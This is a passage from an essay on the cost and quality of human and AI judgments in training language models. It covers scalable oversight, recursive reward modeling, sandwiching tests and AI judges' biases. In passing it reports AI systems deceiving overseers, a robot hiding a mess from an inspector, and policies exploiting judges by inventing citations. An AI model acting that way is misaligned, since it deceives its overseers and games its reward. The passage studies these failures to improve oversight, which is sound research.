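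One can accept the moral argument and still think the estimated price is too high. If developers had needed to pay for every word, they would probably have used less text and chosen it more carefully, so the cost of replacing all of it overstates what they would have spent. Still, pretraining reduced the need for human judgments partly by using other people's unpaid writing.

### A forecast of $100 billion a year

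In *A Stargate for Data*, the commentator willdepue calls the internet a one-time subsidy and expects its free supply of data to run out. Laboratories would then have to pay for private records and for experts who produce new material. The essay estimates current spending on outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

Both figures are the commentator's opinion, and the essay does not break down the $7 billion. Reaching $100 billion in four years would require spending to almost double every year. The forecast assumes that laboratories will invest about as much in data as in computing, and that new methods will not greatly reduce how much data models need. The commentator considers such methods possible but too unpredictable to count on.

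One reason to expect some growth in data spending is that if a model can already do 99 percent of a job, data that teaches it the last 1 percent may let a customer automate the whole job. Such data could be worth a price that once would have been too high. But data spending in this forecast includes licenses for existing documents, so even $100 billion a year would not all pay for human judgment.

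Mercor's projections, as The Information reported them, also suggest that revenue could grow faster than contractors' pay. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar customers spend, compared with about 67 cents now. Mercor also expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from startups and large businesses that want to test or train models for their own use.

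## Whether the difficulty was the number of judgments or their quality

Developers pay for experts because crowdworkers cannot judge some kinds of work, however many a company hires. The complaint that human feedback does not scale can therefore mean that training needs more judgments than people can supply, or that it needs judgments people cannot make well. Almost anyone can judge one customer-service reply, but nobody has time to read a million. A company's own chemists, however, may be unable to tell whether even one design for a new enzyme will work. Cheap AI judges help with the replies, but they help with the enzyme only if they judge better than the chemists or help the chemists judge better.

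### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers call both problems "scalable oversight". In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of a limited oversight budget, and they proposed ways to get more training out of a few human evaluations.

By 2021 the emphasis had begun to change. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), a guide to AI accidents, starts with the older account, in which a system learns from only occasional expert feedback. It then argues that for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, scalable oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than of saving data or labor. People may eventually be unable to tell whether such a system is acting in their interest or deceiving them, and hiring more labelers would not help if it could deceive them all.

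*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The definition does not mention cost.

Surveys from 2023 kept both meanings of "scalable oversight". *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the need for it to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to behavior that is too complex for people to evaluate. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) predicts that it will make human feedback more efficient and extend supervision to goals beyond people's abilities. Casper and colleagues still defined the term by reference to limited resources, though they discussed superhuman systems under the same heading.

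*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the claim that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. The newer meaning is now prominent but has not replaced the older one, so claims of progress can be ambiguous. For example, halving the cost of labels is progress under the 2016 definition but may not be under the 2022 one.

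### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues described problems with both the number and the quality of human judgments in 2018, so the shift in terminology doesn't mean that researchers noticed the quality problem late. They asked whether developers could afford enough feedback, and they proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Such a task might involve machine code that few people can read, a computer network too complex to follow, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear.

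The method starts with easier tasks and works upward:

1. People train an agent with ordinary reward modeling on a task they can judge.
2. This agent helps them evaluate a second agent's work on a harder and broader task. Their assisted judgments train the second agent's reward model.
3. The second agent helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. Another agent, trained as a reviewer, helps the user check whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported. The researchers compare this arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only their own staff, with help from other teams.

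The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and that each assistant's task is narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. People also have to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, because the new agent could behave in any way on an aspect nobody checks. Another agent could look for such gaps.

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next. If each step kept 95 percent of the accuracy of the step before, an agent five steps up would have 77 percent of the original accuracy. Training might instead correct small mistakes along the way, for example by using several assistants or teaching them to look for errors.

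### A test with people who lacked the knowledge

Bowman and colleagues tested a simple form of AI assistance with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get correct answers out of the model without expert help. The researchers then use experts or an answer key to assess how well the participants did.

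The participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialized exams and questions about short stories. The stories were about 5,000 words long and would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
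| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues leave cost out of their definition, but they tested both kinds of difficulty. Participants lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions, but mainly lacked time for the story questions, which educated adults can answer after reading the whole story. The assistant helped with both sets of questions.

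It also made people overconfident about the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. Combined answers with 99 percent confidence, the highest possible, were correct only 81 percent of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

The results come from only four people per task, each of whom answered 100 questions with the model. The researchers had excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), later work on scalable oversight has made progress in limited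 scenarios, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### The charge of misframing

A critic could argue that the early worry about cost misdirected research:

1. Researchers treated the cost of human judgment as the obstacle.
2. The cost fell, and an AI label now costs about a cent.
3. The labels did not become more reliable.
4. Cost was therefore the wrong target, and researchers should have worked on judging well instead of judging cheaply.

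The first premise is only partly true. Christiano's early essay and the 2016 discussion of oversight budgets were mainly about cost, but the 2018 agenda proposed a method for each problem, the number of judgments and their quality. Even the 2016 example of a cleaning robot that hides the mess from a hurried inspector involves bad judgments as well as expensive ones.

The second premise is true of comparisons that a model can make, but not of the judgments of the lawyers, doctors and programmers whom developers still pay by the hour.

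Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Average accuracy is not enough to test it, because two judges with the same accuracy can affect training very differently.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of replies to label and can use either of two judges. Both pick the wrong reply in 10 percent of pairs. Judge A makes random mistakes, so each new vote has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. Judge B always favors a reply that cites a study, even if the study doesn't exist, and this makes it wrong on the same 1,000 pairs every time. The developer collects several votes on each pair and keeps the majority choice:

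| Votes per pair | Wrong labels from judge A | Wrong labels from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 86 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 3 | 1,000 |

If judge A votes three times, the majority is wrong only when at least two votes are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Collecting many cheap labels can therefore remove nearly all of judge A's errors, but none of judge B's.

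Labeling more pairs has the same limitation. If judge A labels many similar pairs once each, it still prefers the better reply nine times out of ten, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would score that reply about 2.2 points higher. A reward model trained on judge B's labels learns to give high scores to invented citations. The policy then writes more of them, so the share of pairs on which judge B is wrong can rise well above 10 percent during training.

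The Atari experiments of 2018 showed a similar difference. Random labeling errors did little harm in most games, but the contractors' shared preference for hitting the ball misled the policy.

Human judges can therefore resemble judge B too. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, for instance when a set of constraints leads many of them to prefer evasive answers. The third premise depends on which systematic errors AI judges make and whether developers can find and correct them.

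### Order, length and authorship

An AI judge may favor a reply because of its place in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far one position's share of wins was from 50 percent. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69 percent of the time.

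Qwen and Gemini Flash were two of the most biased judges, but they gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with reliability scores above 0.95. A developer who checked only for consistency would have approved them both.

The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of 4.1 points on the chat replies that Norman and colleagues used. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which the order affected the same model's verdicts on summaries. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of those cases and the first in both orders in one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders for 55.6 percent of pairs in one dataset of long texts, and that GPT-4o-mini did so for 78.7 percent of pairs in another.

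Developers can correct much of this by asking about each pair in both orders and discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts. At GPT-5.2's rate, they would keep about 44 percent of the pairs and pay for 4.5 verdicts per usable label, which is still cheap. In this case, the low price does make better labels affordable. But the discarded pairs are probably the close ones, so the reward model would be trained on fewer fine distinctions.

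Another well-known bias, the preference for longer answers, has become small. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although they tested only one set of judging instructions.

Researchers disagree about whether AI judges favor their own outputs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. Showing the models' names made the effect about 8 percent smaller, so hiding them does little to prevent it. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and judges also favored answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other research that found a preference for the same family after adjusting for quality.

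*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose output they were scoring. The task had no correct answer, and the judges scored selections instead of generated text, so writing style could not affect the scores. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of which model had made it. This finding is compatible with the result for medical replies if judges respond to something familiar in the wording or content of an answer, which a medical reply contains and a bare selection may not.

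A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem, not because it favors itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring self-preference as how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. This distinction matters much less for training than for explaining the bias, because if the policy and the judge are built from the same model and make the same mistake, the label is wrong under either explanation.

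### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer could try to avoid this by using judges from several companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such a panel helps. They compared judges' choices with trusted labels and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same pairs. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

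**equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)**

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving five open models two kinds of instructions each. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges would never raise this number above 1 / 0.206, or about 4.9.

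More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93 percent of the time, whereas the majority vote of three independent judges with 92 percent accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time.

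On 300 pairs about safety, the same three judges averaged 71 percent accuracy, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 80 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the 3-point drop below the average could be chance, but voting clearly did not provide the expected improvement.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because three good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the labels barely changed their estimate for the ten open models, but those models were wrong far more often. For judges that are wrong on only 8 percent of pairs, a few bad labels could account for much of the correlation.

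*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase, and warned that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as its failures become harder to notice.

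*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel cannot by itself expose an error that all of its judges endorse, so developers need some evidence from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which can reveal shared mistakes and help developers choose a voting method. Somebody has to label those examples carefully, so developers still have to pay for good human judgment, but for less of it.

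### Agreement with experts

The third premise is wrong for questions with objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues tested models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 such questions, including some on mathematics and programming. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with the correct label 67 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, agreed with it 96 percent of the time.

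Agreement with people's preferences between chat replies hardly changed, at 83 percent for GPT-4o and 85 percent for the two newer models. This is probably because people disagree among themselves, so no judge could match all of them. These percentages are also less impressive than they sound, because a judge that guessed would agree with people fairly often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two newer models scored about 0.5. Part of the gap between that score and the percentages probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out.

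*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which AI judges and medical experts agreed between 66 and 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83 percent. The agreement rate depends on the reference chosen, since one judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent.

Experts also disagree with one another on difficult questions. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), agreement scores on complex medical reasoning ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 between AI judges and the average of two experts who rated emotional support. The two experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on which quality they rated. An average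 varies less than one person's ratings, so these figures do not show that the AI judges were better than either expert.

A test on research reports is more favorable to AI. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58 percent. But the experts compared only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error on the judge's 68 percent runs from 54 to 80 percent.

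*AI Consilium* (2026) cites less favorable results. In one study of real medical cases, ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another study, the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends testing judges separately on each criterion, since a judge that recognizes missing facts may still be poor at recognizing unsafe treatment.

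A judge that agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with each other may still not be an equal substitute for them. Asking more experts will reduce their differences if these are partly random, but asking the judge again won't reduce differences that are systematic.

Agreement with experts may not be a good test on some tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness for research tasks that are hard to supervise, and that AI systems doing such research are likely to produce more undetected systematic errors than people would.

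### Whether cost was the wrong target

The third premise is therefore true of only some errors. AI judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers, and developers can fix some biases cheaply, but shared mistakes persist.

Even if that were entirely true, the conclusion would not follow, because the quality of a judgment often depends on how much someone can spend on it. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that scalable oversight is mainly useful for actions that people could understand after a long investigation, when investigating every action that way would cost too much. Developers have to set an oversight budget per action, and this determines how subtle a problem they can detect.

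Suppose a company has $100,000 to review the changes an AI agent makes to its software. At $20 an hour, that pays for 5,000 hours of review. If there are 100,000 changes, each gets three minutes, and reviewers will almost certainly miss a security flaw that takes four hours to find. If there are 1,000 changes, each gets five hours, and the same reviewers could find the flaw. At three minutes per change, their lack of time could be mistaken for an inability to judge the work.

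Shlegeris suggests that developers may eventually train powerful models on far fewer but far more expensive labels. Whether this would work depends on how much large models can learn from each label, which he considers an important open question. He also distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late. A five-hour review may be affordable but still delay an agent that is waiting for permission to act.

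Casper and colleagues also treat cost and quality as connected. They describe careless mistakes as a tractable problem that better methods could address. They list both people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks and the need to trade quality against cost as fundamental limitations of RLHF.

The worry about cost also led to useful methods. Christiano proposed a learned evaluator, or reward model, to reduce the need for human feedback, and he and his colleagues then showed that it worked. Their success does not prove that cost was the most important problem. But without reward models, developers could not have trained systems on human preferences at the scale they did, and there would have been fewer capable systems whose work was hard to judge.

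The cost of expert judgment remains a problem. Ye and Benton observe that much research on scalable oversight deals with work too difficult for any human to supervise. They instead studied tasks that experts can judge, but not as fast as models produce outputs. The forum post *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* likewise argues that all available human labor would not be enough to make AI systems robustly safe, so training will probably have to make better use of each judgment.

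The critic has a stronger case where more time does not help. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people looking for errors in AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical ones, even with unlimited time. Shlegeris acknowledges that some actions could be too subtle to assess even with a project's entire budget, though he thinks this is unlikely for early systems that are not much smarter than people.

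For such cases, researchers have mainly proposed AI assistance, as in recursive reward modeling. *Quick thoughts* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because people need trustworthy assistants to tell whether an AI system is trustworthy. Current judges already share errors, and an assistant built from a model similar to the policy may likewise overlook the same flaws the policy does. The person relying on it may then become more confident without becoming more accurate.
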